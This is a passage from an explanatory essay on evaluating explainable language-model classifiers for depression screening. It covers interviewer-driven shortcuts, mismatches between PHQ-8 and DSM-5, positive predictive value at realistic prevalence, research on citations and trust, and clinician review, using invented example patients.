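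Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and extended it to two other collections. E-DAIC uses a fully automatic version of Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italians whom clinicians had assessed, conducted by interviewers with instructions to say as little as possible. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Interviews | Classifier | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
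|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph model | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph model | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph model | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Longformer scored 0.73 with Ellie's words, compared with 0.84 in the earlier study, even though both studies used the same 35 development interviews. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, it did clearly worse with her words than with the participants'. The shortcut exists, but its strength varies a lot with the classifier and the sample.

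The very high scores on ANDROIDS may also have another cause. Watawana and colleagues had to create the interviewer's transcript for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC by running speech-recognition software on the gaps between the participant's turns. In one printed E-DAIC exchange, the interviewer's line is "Thanks for watching!", which the software presumably invented. Some of the "interviewer's words" may therefore reflect pauses or background noise.

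These classifiers detect a past diagnosis through one interviewer's habits, which other interviewers may not share. If an interviewer asks everyone about therapy, the classifiers could label far too many people as depressed. They could also miss someone in a first episode of depression, because the interviewer would have no earlier diagnosis to ask about.

An explanation with citations wouldn't reveal any of this. Omar, for example, was diagnosed ten years ago, so the interviewer may have asked him, "Do you still go to therapy now?" If the classifier labeled him because of that question, its explanation could still quote his low mood, his early waking and the football he skips. Those quotations would be accurate and would match the criteria. The explanation couldn't cite the interviewer's question, because it can include only the participant's words and passages from the knowledge base. People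 who are asked this question often do have symptoms, so the model will usually find something suitable to quote.

R-GCRED removes the interviewer's words, so the classifier can't use them directly. The replies may still give away some of her questions, as "I haven't gone since I was a teenager" reveals that someone asked about therapy. The experiments also used classifiers trained on these interviews. A language model that is only prompted has not learned Ellie's habits through such training, but it could still infer a diagnosis from "how long ago were you diagnosed".

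Removing one symptom at a time would not expose the shortcut, because neither Omar's label nor Lena's would change, even though Lena's classifier counts all her symptoms. To tell the two classifiers apart, a tester has to remove all the cited symptoms together and leave the interviewer's questions in place. Lena's label should then change to "not depressed", while Omar's would stay the same. The tester can confirm the cause by restoring Omar's symptoms and deleting the questions about therapy, along with any replies that reveal them.

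## What the label measures in a screening tool

Tomas, another invented participant, tells an automated interviewer that he has had no energy since the spring, sleeps ten hours a night and still wakes up tired, loses track of conversations at work and feels down more often than not. An evidence-only classifier gives him 3 points each for fatigue and sleep and 2 each for concentration and low mood, for a total of 10, and labels him "likely depressed". The quotations it cites are real and describe Tomas, and deleting them changes the label. He also scored 10 on the PHQ-8 he filled in that morning. A month later, a blood test shows that he has an underactive thyroid, and his symptoms clear up with treatment.

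The label correctly predicted his questionnaire score, but it was wrong as a claim that he had major depression, because DSM-5 excludes symptoms due to another medical condition. A reader could check every citation without finding the mistake, since the explanation was supported and faithful.

### Questionnaires, interviews and self-disclosure

Screening picks out people who should have a fuller assessment. A diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion about which disorder, if any, a person has. It was reasonable for a screening tool to flag Tomas, and the assessment found his thyroid problem. A doctor who treated the same printout as a diagnosis and prescribed antidepressants without a blood test would have harmed him.

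Developers judge their classifiers against one of several reference standards, and "depressed" means something different under each. With a questionnaire such as the PHQ-8, people rate their own symptoms. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* (Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues, 2025) points out that stigma or limited self-awareness can affect the answers, although people can also report experiences that an observer would miss. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) states that clinician-administered scales estimate severity more reliably, particularly when compared with forms that people complete unsupervised.

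Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) compare the two main kinds of diagnostic interview in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer can add questions and uses clinical judgment to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word and needs no clinical training. Fully structured interviews may give more consistent results but be worse at identifying major depression.

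Social-media researchers often label users as depressed based on self-disclosure, such as a post saying "I was diagnosed with depression". Usually nobody confirms the diagnosis or asks whether it is still current, and the comparison group may include depressed people who never mention it. For *WPG-MoE* (2026), annotators sorted users with a positive label by the evidence in their posts. Some had disclosed a diagnosis or treatment, some had described symptoms repeatedly over time, and some had posted mostly about unrelated things, with a few posts about a crisis such as self-harm. A classifier that has to explain every positive label by listing symptoms will have little to quote for some of these users.

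The human evaluation in *PAT* (2026) may show this problem. *PAT* took 100 users labeled depressed from each of two collections, SWDD and eRisk2018, and checked whether their posts expressed the symptoms that the model had ranked highest. The top symptom appeared in the posts of 90.0% of users in SWDD but only 61.1% in eRisk2018. For the top three symptoms, the figures were 87.3% and 52.6%. The lower eRisk2018 figures could mean that the model often named the wrong symptoms or that many of those users were labeled depressed without having written much about symptoms, and the evaluation doesn't show which.

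### How closely the PHQ matches an interview

Many studies have compared the PHQ questionnaires with interviews, mostly using the PHQ-9. A meta-analysis cited in *HiMA-MDD* found that the PHQ-8 is about as accurate as the PHQ-9. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with major depression (or, in the student study, a depressive episode) who score at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below the cut-off.

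| People tested with the PHQ-9 | Type of interview | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many studies combined | Semi-structured | 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Many studies combined | Fully structured | 8 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 560 university students | Fully structured | 11 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Primary care patients in Botswana | MINI, a short structured interview | 10 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

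The top row comes from *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, the next two from *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic*, and the last from *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*.

The questionnaire appears more accurate when compared with semi-structured interviews, which are probably closer to a real diagnosis. But even by that standard, it misses 15% of people with major depression and flags 15% of people without it.

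Some of the variation in cut-offs is due to chance. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* draws on 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 10% had major depression. The typical study included only 28 people with the disorder, and the cut-off that worked best ranged from 3 to 18. According to *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, choosing the best cut-off after seeing the results exaggerates accuracy. RED's developers took a similar risk when they lowered their cut-off from 10 to 8, because their development set contained only 12 people above the usual cut-off.

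### Labels from one standard, citations from another

Suppose developers train a classifier to predict whether someone scores 10 or more on the PHQ-8, then have it cite DSM-5 in its explanations. The citations look appropriate because the symptoms largely overlap, but the PHQ-8 and DSM-5 use different rules for getting from symptoms to a conclusion.

| | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | DSM-5 major depressive disorder |
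|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Eight | The same eight areas, plus thoughts of death or suicide |
| Rule | Add 0 to 3 points per symptom | At least five symptoms in the same two weeks |
| Low mood or loss of interest | Not required | At least one required |
| Distress or impairment | Not scored | Required |
| Other causes | Not considered | Must not be due to a substance or another medical condition |
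| Past mania | Not considered | Rules out the diagnosis |
| Who decides | The person | A clinician |

Someone who scores 3 each for sleep, fatigue and appetite and 1 for concentration reaches the cut-off without low mood or loss of interest. DSM-5 would not allow a diagnosis of major depression in that case, however severe the four symptoms were. The total also weights every item equally. *Robust and Explainable Depression Identification from Speech Using Vowel-Based Ensemble Learning Approaches* (2024) objects that feeling hopeless is a more serious symptom than trouble concentrating.

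In the 100 studies, at least a quarter of the people with major depression scored 9 or lower on the PHQ-9, although by the wording of the DSM-5 rule, anyone who meets it should easily pass the cut-off. Five symptoms nearly every day are worth 15 points, and still 12 on the PHQ-8 if one of the five is suicidal thoughts. The mismatch may arise because people describe themselves differently on a form and in conversation.

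Saidi and Almulla built R-GCRED's knowledge base from both PHQ and DSM-5 symptoms, including an entry on functional impairment, but they trained the network to match PHQ-8 scores. The network therefore uses evidence of impairment only to the extent that it helps predict the questionnaire score, and it can give a positive label without any such evidence. If the system quotes someone who has stopped going to work, a reader may wrongly think it has checked the DSM-5 requirement for impairment.

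Developers can avoid the mismatch by citing the rule behind the labels. *HiMA-MDD* does roughly this, with scoring instructions for each PHQ-8 item, a fixed way of adding the scores and a fixed threshold. A rule like "More than half the days scores 2 points" sounds less authoritative than a line from DSM-5, but it shows the reader what the system is meant to estimate.

Even with matching rules, the items are hard to predict from an interview. Teferra and colleagues had seven models estimate the PHQ-8 answers of 100 DAIC-WOZ participants. The best, GPT-4o, gave the exact answer 48.9% of the time on average. With each item reduced to two categories, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.9%, but much of that came from items where most people fall in the same category. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.25. For slowed or restless movement, one model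 reached 94% accuracy, yet five of the seven did no better than chance on the corrected measure.

### What a short text leaves open

A post that reads "can't sleep, can't eat, what's the point" contains evidence of several symptoms. It doesn't show whether the symptoms have lasted two days or two months, whether the writer is still managing at work, or whether the writer has just stopped taking a medication. More posts may show how long the symptoms have lasted. They are less likely to rule out other causes, because people often don't know the cause. Tomas, for example, couldn't have mentioned his thyroid because nobody had tested it.

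According to *ReDSM5*, clinicians assess each symptom separately and probe for concrete evidence before they make a diagnosis. A classifier that receives a finished text can't ask questions, and the results on *MENTALBENCH* suggest that models have difficulty with details of timing even when the text includes them.

A screening tool can, however, report what is missing. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) prompts a model to mark each of nine symptoms as "present", "absent" or "unclear". The first two require a verbatim quotation, and "unclear" means that the post doesn't address the symptom. A developer could extend these answers to the other DSM-5 requirements. Tomas's printout would then include "lasted two weeks: present", with his remark about the spring, and "medical cause ruled out: unclear". His label might stay the same, but a doctor would see which question to ask next.

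### Labels that come with evidence

Another approach is to change the reference labels so that they follow the criteria the classifier will cite. Cao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Human-Centered Framework for Explainable Depression Symptom Annotation*, object that many depression datasets have labels with no structured evidence, no reasons for individual symptoms and no traceable link to DSM-5-TR. Their framework, published in July 2026, produces labels in three stages:

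1. A language model selects passages from a person's text that may be evidence.
2. It compares the evidence with each DSM-5-TR criterion.
3. It combines the results into a diagnostic label and a severity level for the whole case.

Experts check and correct the output. The system stores worked examples in one memory and lessons from the corrections in another, so later annotations can improve without retraining the model. It also exports the evidence, the reasoning and a history of every edit. Someone who doubts a label could then see which criterion it is based on and whether an expert changed it.

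Cao and colleagues report that in a pilot study the framework made annotations more consistent and reduced manual revision. They have not yet tested whether the memories help over repeated rounds of feedback. Experts who start from the same draft will tend to agree with one another even where the draft is wrong, so consistency is limited evidence that their labels are correct. The experts can apply a criterion only to what the text contains, so they could have given Tomas a careful, fully documented label of major depression. The framework is meant for building datasets, not for diagnosing people, and a documented label is more useful in a dataset than "depressed" alone.

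In some datasets, models supply labels with little or no expert review. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to label Bengali comments for depression. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.611, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding its labels to the training data measurably improved the classifier. Such labeling is useful where expert annotators are scarce. But the agreement shows only that the model labels comments much as the annotators do, and the annotators hadn't assessed the people who wrote them.

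*LongCounsel-8* (2026) first sets a PHQ-8 score for each session, based on real questionnaire data, and then uses language models to generate a counseling conversation to fit that score. The intended score is known exactly, but the client is artificial. After each session, the simulated client also fills in the PHQ-8, which produces a second label for the same conversation.

### How many positive results are right

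The share of positive results that are correct depends on how common depression is among the people screened. Call that share the positive predictive value (PPV):

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

This example uses a classifier with R-GCRED's sensitivity of 0.82 and an assumed specificity of 0.85. The results table for R-GCRED doesn't include specificity, but its other scores imply about 0.88. In DAIC-WOZ, 30% of participants count as depressed. Major depression affects perhaps 10% to 20% of patients in medical settings, and one estimate for people of all ages is 4.7%.

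| Per 1,000 people screened | 30% depressed | 10% depressed | 5% depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 246 | 82 | 41 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 105 | 135 | 143 |
| Depressed but missed | 54 | 18 | 9 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 70% | 38% | 22% |

The classifier is the same in every column. At 5% prevalence, nearly four out of five people labeled "likely depressed" are not depressed, because there are so many more non-depressed people to misclassify. Even with a specificity of 0.88, only about 26% of positives would be correct. This many false positives can be acceptable if the next step is a short conversation with a nurse, but not if the label goes into someone's medical record.

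These figures treat the PHQ-8 as the truth. Measured against a semi-structured interview, the classifier's errors add to the questionnaire's. Of people with major depression, 85% score 10 or more, and the classifier flags 82% of those. The other 15% score lower, and it flags 15% of those by mistake:

$$\text{sensitivity}=0.85\times0.82+0.15\times0.15\approx0.72$$

$$\text{specificity}=0.85\times0.85+0.15\times0.18\approx0.75$$

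At 5% prevalence, only about 13% of positive results would then be correct. This assumes that the classifier's result depends only on which side of the cut-off a person falls. The figure could be higher if people who play down their symptoms on the form speak more openly in the interview.

### Why false positives can come with good explanations

Some of the 143 mistakes among the 184 positive printouts in the last column will have obvious faults in their explanations, like the quotation about Nora's sister, but many will be hard to spot. A classifier that computes its label from evidence gives a positive one only when it has found enough, so its false positives are the people without depression whose words most resemble those of depressed people. Many will be tired, sleep badly or have had a hard month. Their quotations will be real, and the same criterion passages will fit them.

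The published evaluations rarely test this directly. *PAT* checked explanations only for users labeled depressed. Experts rated R-GCRED's evidence without regard to the final prediction, which suited their purpose, but their ratings can't show whether wrong labels came with worse evidence. The higher scores for correct diagnoses in Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggest that explanations may help indicate whether a label is correct. But the reference labels were based on the same conversations, so a case like Tomas's, where the deciding fact isn't in the text, would count as correct.

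A useful test would give clinicians a mixture of true and false positives, as judged by a separate interview, and measure how often they could tell which was which from the printout. The proportion of true positives should match the setting where the tool will be used, because a reader who accepts every convincing explanation will be right far more often at 30% prevalence than at 5%.

### Probabilities and abstentions

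A calibrated probability gives the reader something that no quotation can, which is how often people with similar results turn out to be depressed. But it holds only for a population like the one used for calibration. Omar's formula gave him a probability of 0.83. Suppose it was calibrated on a group in which 30% were depressed, as in DAIC-WOZ, and a clinic now uses it where the rate is 5%. If depressed and non-depressed people talk the same way in both places, the correction works through odds:

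$$\frac{0.83}{0.17}\times\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.30/0.70}\approx0.60$$

Odds of 0.60 correspond to a probability of about 0.37. Omar's words and the criteria are unchanged, but his chance of being depressed is less than half the figure on the printout.

The recommendation also depends on a value judgment. Saidi and Almulla treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary referral, so R-GCRED recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above 1/(1+2), or one third. They describe the ratio as a design assumption, not a measurement. At 5% prevalence, Omar's corrected probability would still be just above the threshold, but a printed probability of 0.75 would fall to 0.27 and no longer lead to a recommendation. Developers could print the assumed prevalence and the threshold in one line next to the label.

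Almost any long text contains something a system can quote, so citations alone don't show that there is enough evidence for a decision. R-GCRED can therefore abstain from making a recommendation. Developers should check whose cases it leaves undecided. A severely depressed person may give very short answers, and a result of "insufficient evidence" could then delay the help they need unless a person follows up.

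Neither safeguard would have caught the error about Tomas. He gave plenty of consistent evidence, so the system had no reason to abstain. A well-calibrated probability of 0.8 would mean that about one in five people given that score are not depressed, but no one could tell from it that Tomas was one of them.

### A review of 66 studies

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of general-purpose language models, 29 of them on screening and diagnosis. Thirteen of the 29 used written vignettes or simulations, 14 used existing records or interviews, and only two were prospective, meaning they collected new data as people used or responded to the system. One of the two found that a GPT-based screen agreed well with clinical diagnoses and did better than a PHQ questionnaire, but its sample was very small. The other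 used a model to rate the sentiment of short written responses, and these ratings predicted later depression severity but did not provide a diagnosis.

Eight studies reported results similar enough to combine. The reviewers pooled these results by model, with four or five estimates for each. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall. The last column gives the PPV calculated from the pooled values.

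| Model | Sensitivity (prediction interval) | Specificity (prediction interval) | Positives right at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 (0.02–1.00) | 0.77 (0.10–0.99) | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | 0.96 (0.95–0.96) | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.61 (0.10–0.96) | 0.94 (0.87–0.96) | 35% |

GPT-4 found the largest share of cases, but its positive results would be the least reliable where depression is rare, because specificity matters more there. I would not rank the models on this basis, since the estimates come from different studies. The intervals for sensitivity cover nearly every possible value, so the pooled averages are almost useless for predicting how a model would perform in a new clinic. The narrow interval for GPT-3.5's specificity is odd, because the review attributes 82% of the variation between those estimates to something other than chance.

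The pooled studies also covered different conditions, including depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk, and their reference standards ranged from questionnaires to psychiatrists' diagnoses. On a standard quality checklist, 29 of the 48 non-randomized studies in the full review met at least four of five criteria. The most common weakness was the choice of participants. In 21 of the 48, the sample was unrepresentative or it was impossible to tell whether it was representative. Fifteen reported controlling for confounding. Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low. They also note weaker results for disorders that depend on the timing of symptoms, such as depression around childbirth.

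The review excluded fine-tuned models and systems with retrieval, so it doesn't measure how well classifiers with a knowledge base work. The models it pooled are also several generations old. Newer models may well extract symptoms more accurately, but they can't recover a fact that the person never mentioned, and they still need testing against a sound reference standard.

### Adolescents, languages and other groups

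Accuracy in one group may not carry over to another, and the definition of evidence sometimes changes too. Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, tested three models on 85 clinical notes about 22 patients aged 15 to 17. Annotators had marked 16 kinds of symptom. FLAN-T5, the smallest model, had a precision (the share of reported symptoms that were correct) of 78%. Llama 3 found 90% of the symptoms but reported too many that weren't there. The models received different prompts and different amounts of text, so their results aren't directly comparable, and 22 patients are too few to show how any of the models would perform in general.

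Under the annotation rules, if a caregiver reported that a patient was eating too little, the annotators marked low appetite as present even if the patient disagreed. If a patient had missed weeks of school but denied any trouble going, they based the label on the behavior. They also treated symptoms from more than a month before the note as historical. These choices are defensible for teenagers, who may find it hard to describe their feelings, but they would produce different labels from a self-report questionnaire. Using someone else's account was a mistake in Nora's printout, but here it can be good evidence as long as the account is about the patient.

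Results from three studies in German, Italian and Japanese can't show that a tool works better in one language than another, because they use different measures. In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a German model to predict clinicians' ratings on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which scores each symptom from 0 to 6. Its predictions were within one point of the clinician's rating 79% to 88% of the time, depending on the symptom, but exactly right only 35% to 49% of the time. Nearly half of the 126 interviews were synthetic, which may have made the task easier. Weber and colleagues also cite an Italian study with 30% to 60% accuracy on single items and a Japanese one whose predicted totals correlated at 0.86 with clinicians' totals.

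The accuracy of the questionnaire behind the labels can also vary. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.86 and specificity of 0.80, but the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 12 across studies. At 10% prevalence, 27% of positive questionnaire results would be correct using the Botswana figures from the earlier table, compared with 39% using the pooled semi-structured figures. A classifier could therefore reproduce the questionnaire's results perfectly in two settings and still be wrong more often in one of them.

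There is little direct evidence on demographic differences. The review by Leung and colleagues mentions demographic bias in a study of diagnostic vignettes and notes that most research was in English. *Large Language Models for Depression Detection* describes a study that used balanced datasets in English, Spanish and Dutch to examine how age, gender and language affect severity ratings. Developers who want to make claims about a particular group need this kind of comparison, with sensitivity, specificity and calibration reported separately for each group. One person's results can't show, for example, that a tool misses more depressed men than women.

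## Whether clinicians and patients can carry out the checks

Suppose a nurse at Nora's clinic, Nora herself, and an auditor hired by the clinic want to check Nora's printout. All three have the transcript, and the auditor can also change the system's inputs and rerun it. The table shows how far each can get with the five questions from the first section.

| Question | Nurse | Nora | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
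| Is the source sound and relevant? | Can judge from training | Can read the passage, but may not know if it is complete or current | Can inspect the whole knowledge base |
| Is the quotation real? | Can compare it with the transcript | Can also compare it with what she remembers saying | Can have a program check every case |
| Does the cited text support the inference? | Can judge, and can ask Nora what she meant | Knows whom and what she was talking about | Can have experts judge a sample |
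| Did the cited material affect the label? | Cannot test | Cannot test | Can delete or edit text and rerun the system |
| Does the label measure the mental state? | Can arrange a full assessment | Can supply facts that the interview missed | Can compare many labels with diagnoses |

Nora is the best person to catch the mistake about her sister, and she knows whether she was exhausted before she changed shifts. But she may not know that a major depressive episode requires five symptoms, or that a PHQ-8 score is not a diagnosis. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake generative AI output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy, quality or biases.

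Only someone who can rerun the system can test what influenced the label, and their access determines which influences they can test. An auditor who can only submit transcripts could test the influence of Nora's remark about exhaustion, but not that of the DSM-5 line on fatigue. Testing the DSM-5 line would require editing the passages the model receives, which a vendor may not allow.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

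Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. A person can either trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less work than solving the maze.

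Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, in which people made decisions with advice and explanations from an AI system. The tasks included predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and answering trivia questions. People with AI help passed the test if they did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They passed in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who received only the AI's answer and its confidence also passed, so the explanations may have added nothing.

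The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. Their table also shows whether the combination did better, but not by how much. None of the tasks concerned mental health. The closest was sepsis treatment, where a person using the AI with explanations of which features mattered did no better than the person or the AI alone.

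The argument applies differently to the two kinds of claim a psychological classifier makes. A claim about a symptom, such as "Nora reports constant tiredness", is like a trivia answer with a passage from a trusted source, because reading the quotation in context settles it. A diagnostic label, such as "Nora is likely depressed", is more like a prediction that someone will reoffend, because the deciding facts may not be in the text, just as Tomas's thyroid problem was not in his. Citations should therefore help a nurse more with single symptoms than with the label.

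Even for mazes, checking a drawn path can show that there is a way out, but not that there is none. If the path crosses a wall, another path may still work. Likewise, the nurse can reject the quotation about Nora's sister without learning whether Nora herself has lost interest in things.

Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. An explanation that is wrong about how the system reached its answer can still help if the answer is easy to check. That seems right for Nora's symptoms. But when the nurse can't verify the label from the text, she has to rely partly on the system's record with other people. That record may not hold in her clinic if the classifier bases its labels on an interviewer's questions about therapy. The auditor needs faithful explanations or direct tests to find out whether it does.

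### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how citations affect trust. Each of 303 people recruited online asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people received relevant links, and others links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

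| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The increase is real but small, less than a fifth of the standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result looks more certain than it is.

Even the relevant links had no influence on the answers, because the software found them by running a web search on each finished answer and attaching the top results. People therefore gave higher ratings to answers whose citations were added afterwards, as in a label-first classifier.

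According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of 0.13. The only direct comparison was between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had checked. Average trust was 7.73 without citations and 7.55 with the checked random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is also skewed, since people who check citations may already be suspicious.

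Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), even though checking only meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Of the people shown five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. People who checked a random citation did not trust the next answers any less.

The participants were members of the public asking general questions with nothing at stake, and the study measured their trust rather than whether they made correct decisions. A nurse caring for a patient has more reason to check. Developers still have reason not to treat readers' trust as evidence that citations work, because trust rose while participants left nine in ten cited answers unchecked.

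### What practitioners asked for

In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) worked with mental health practitioners on DepressionSymp, which sorts phrases from a person's writing into categories such as emotional distress, risk and medical conditions. Six practitioners reviewed the first version in February 2025, and eight others reviewed the second in August. In individual 90-minute workshops, each practitioner marked up five online posts, then compared the result with the system's output and discussed it.

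The first version had five categories and put social withdrawal, money problems and major life changes under "lifestyle". The practitioners often saw these as indirect signs of depression, so the researchers expanded the system to ten categories. In the second round, many practitioners estimated that the output matched their own reading by about 80% to 95%. They liked that it kept the client's own words, and several thought a summary before the first session would save time.

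The practitioners were much warier about risk. One said, "if you took risk, I think it's pretty trustworthy", apparently meaning if risk were taken out. The system had flagged a remark about medication as a risk where a practitioner saw ordinary medication use. The practitioners wanted every risk flag to include the original sentence and an explanation, and they wanted the system to separate thoughts of suicide from plans and immediate intent. One also suggested letting clients review the summary and dispute it before anyone acts on it, which would bring in the knowledge that only Nora has.

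Practitioners in the workshops also disagreed with how the first version rated severity, and no quotation could settle the disagreement. The first version counted symptoms, rating five as mild, six or seven as moderate, and more than seven as severe. Practitioners instead considered how dark the language was, how isolated the person seemed and how much daily life had suffered. Some would call a case severe with only four or five symptoms if the person also seemed lonely.

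The study by Alotaibi and colleagues is good evidence about what practitioners want, but it doesn't show that they can catch errors. The researchers did not plant mistakes in the output or measure whether it changed anyone's decisions. Several practitioners accepted symptoms that the system had found and they had missed, but the study had no independent judgment to show whether they were right to accept them or were swayed by the output.

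An earlier study of suicide risk came closer to testing explanations against experts. In *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models*, Stern, Goh and colleagues had four models from the Llama 2 family rate Reddit posts as no, low, medium or high risk and explain each rating with quotes. Five doctoral students in psychology rated a few posts each and wrote their own explanations. The students agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.61).

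The researchers then measured how many words the two sets of explanations shared. On the expert-labeled posts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score on one of the two measures (0.495, where 1 is a complete match). It also had the lowest F1 of the four models for the risk rating itself (0.32), so an explanation can evidently resemble an expert's even when the label is wrong.

The printed examples are more informative than the scores. The invented post mentions sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide". One model's explanation for its low-risk rating was a history of cutting, which the post never mentions, as Stern and colleagues point out. A second model's output included the claim that there was no explicit mention of suicide, and a third's described school as an activity that the writer used to enjoy. Anyone can spot these errors in seconds,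 but only by checking the post. The students did not use the models' explanations to make decisions, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed the errors.

### The cost of checking

Ding and colleagues recorded whether people checked a citation but not how long it took. Nora's explanation has four quotations and two criterion passages. If the nurse needs about half a minute to find each one and read the text around it, checking all six takes about three minutes. The interviews that Zhang and colleagues used averaged about 1,100 words, which takes around five minutes to read in full. For a short interview, then, checking the citations is only a couple of minutes faster than reading the whole interview, which also shows the nurse whatever the system left out.

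Retrieval saves much more reading when someone has written hundreds of forum posts and no clinician will read them all. But the reader then depends far more on what the system selects.

The workload also grows with false positives. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, the classifier flags 184 of every 1,000 people. Checking their printouts at three minutes each takes about nine hours. Nobody is likely to check the other 816, although nine of them are depressed.

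Selective quotation is a harder problem than the time the checks take. A nurse who looks up each of Nora's quotations in the transcript may overlook the night shift, and nothing in the printout points to the remark about choir. She could find every quotation and still miss the best evidence against the label.

### Evidence for, against and missing

Fok and Weld make a similar point by changing the maze task so that the system has to find the nearest of three exits and draws a path to one of them. The person can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could then compare them. They did not test this, but it fits Nora's case well because the nurse has to compare depression with other explanations, and the printout presents evidence for only one.

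A display for Nora could look like this:

| Symptom | Evidence for | Evidence against, or another explanation | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | "I'm exhausted all the time" | "I moved to the night shift three weeks ago" | Was she this tired before? |
| Disturbed sleep | "I sleep maybe four hours in the daytime" | The same night shift | How does she sleep on days off? |
| Loss of interest | None about Nora | "I still go to choir on Sundays, I look forward to that all week" | Has she dropped anything else? |
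| Low self-worth | "I felt pretty useless for a couple of days" | It followed a telling-off and passed | Has it happened at other times? |
| Low mood, appetite, concentration, movement | None | None | The interviewer never asked |

The nurse can use the last column for questions to ask Nora, and the empty cell under "loss of interest" makes the error about the sister hard to repeat. Some of the parts already exist. For example, R-GCRED extracts contradicting evidence, and *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* includes an "unclear" answer.

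Alotaibi and colleagues propose similar features for DepressionSymp but have not built or tested them. The system would compare the outputs of several models, flag contradictions separately, ask follow-up questions where information is missing, and explain how each gap affects the interpretation.

Fok and Weld describe a more radical version, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options but recommends none. The person then has to form a judgment rather than approve one. This may reduce anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first answer one sees, but it takes more effort and time. They report no experiment on such a display.

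The "against" column may not work as well as it appears to. The model that missed the choir could also leave it out of this column, and a reader who sees the column empty may then feel surer than before. The system can also put evidence in the wrong row, for example by listing choir as evidence against Nora's fatigue.

A fair trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the transcript alone, the label with a probability, the label with supporting citations, or the full display. It would compare their decisions with the results of a separate diagnostic interview and record how long they took. The group with only a label and a probability is essential, because in three of Fok and Weld's comparisons people did just as well without an explanation.

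### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside device regulation. Congress set four criteria for this in 2016, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals from sensors and tests.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms.
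3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

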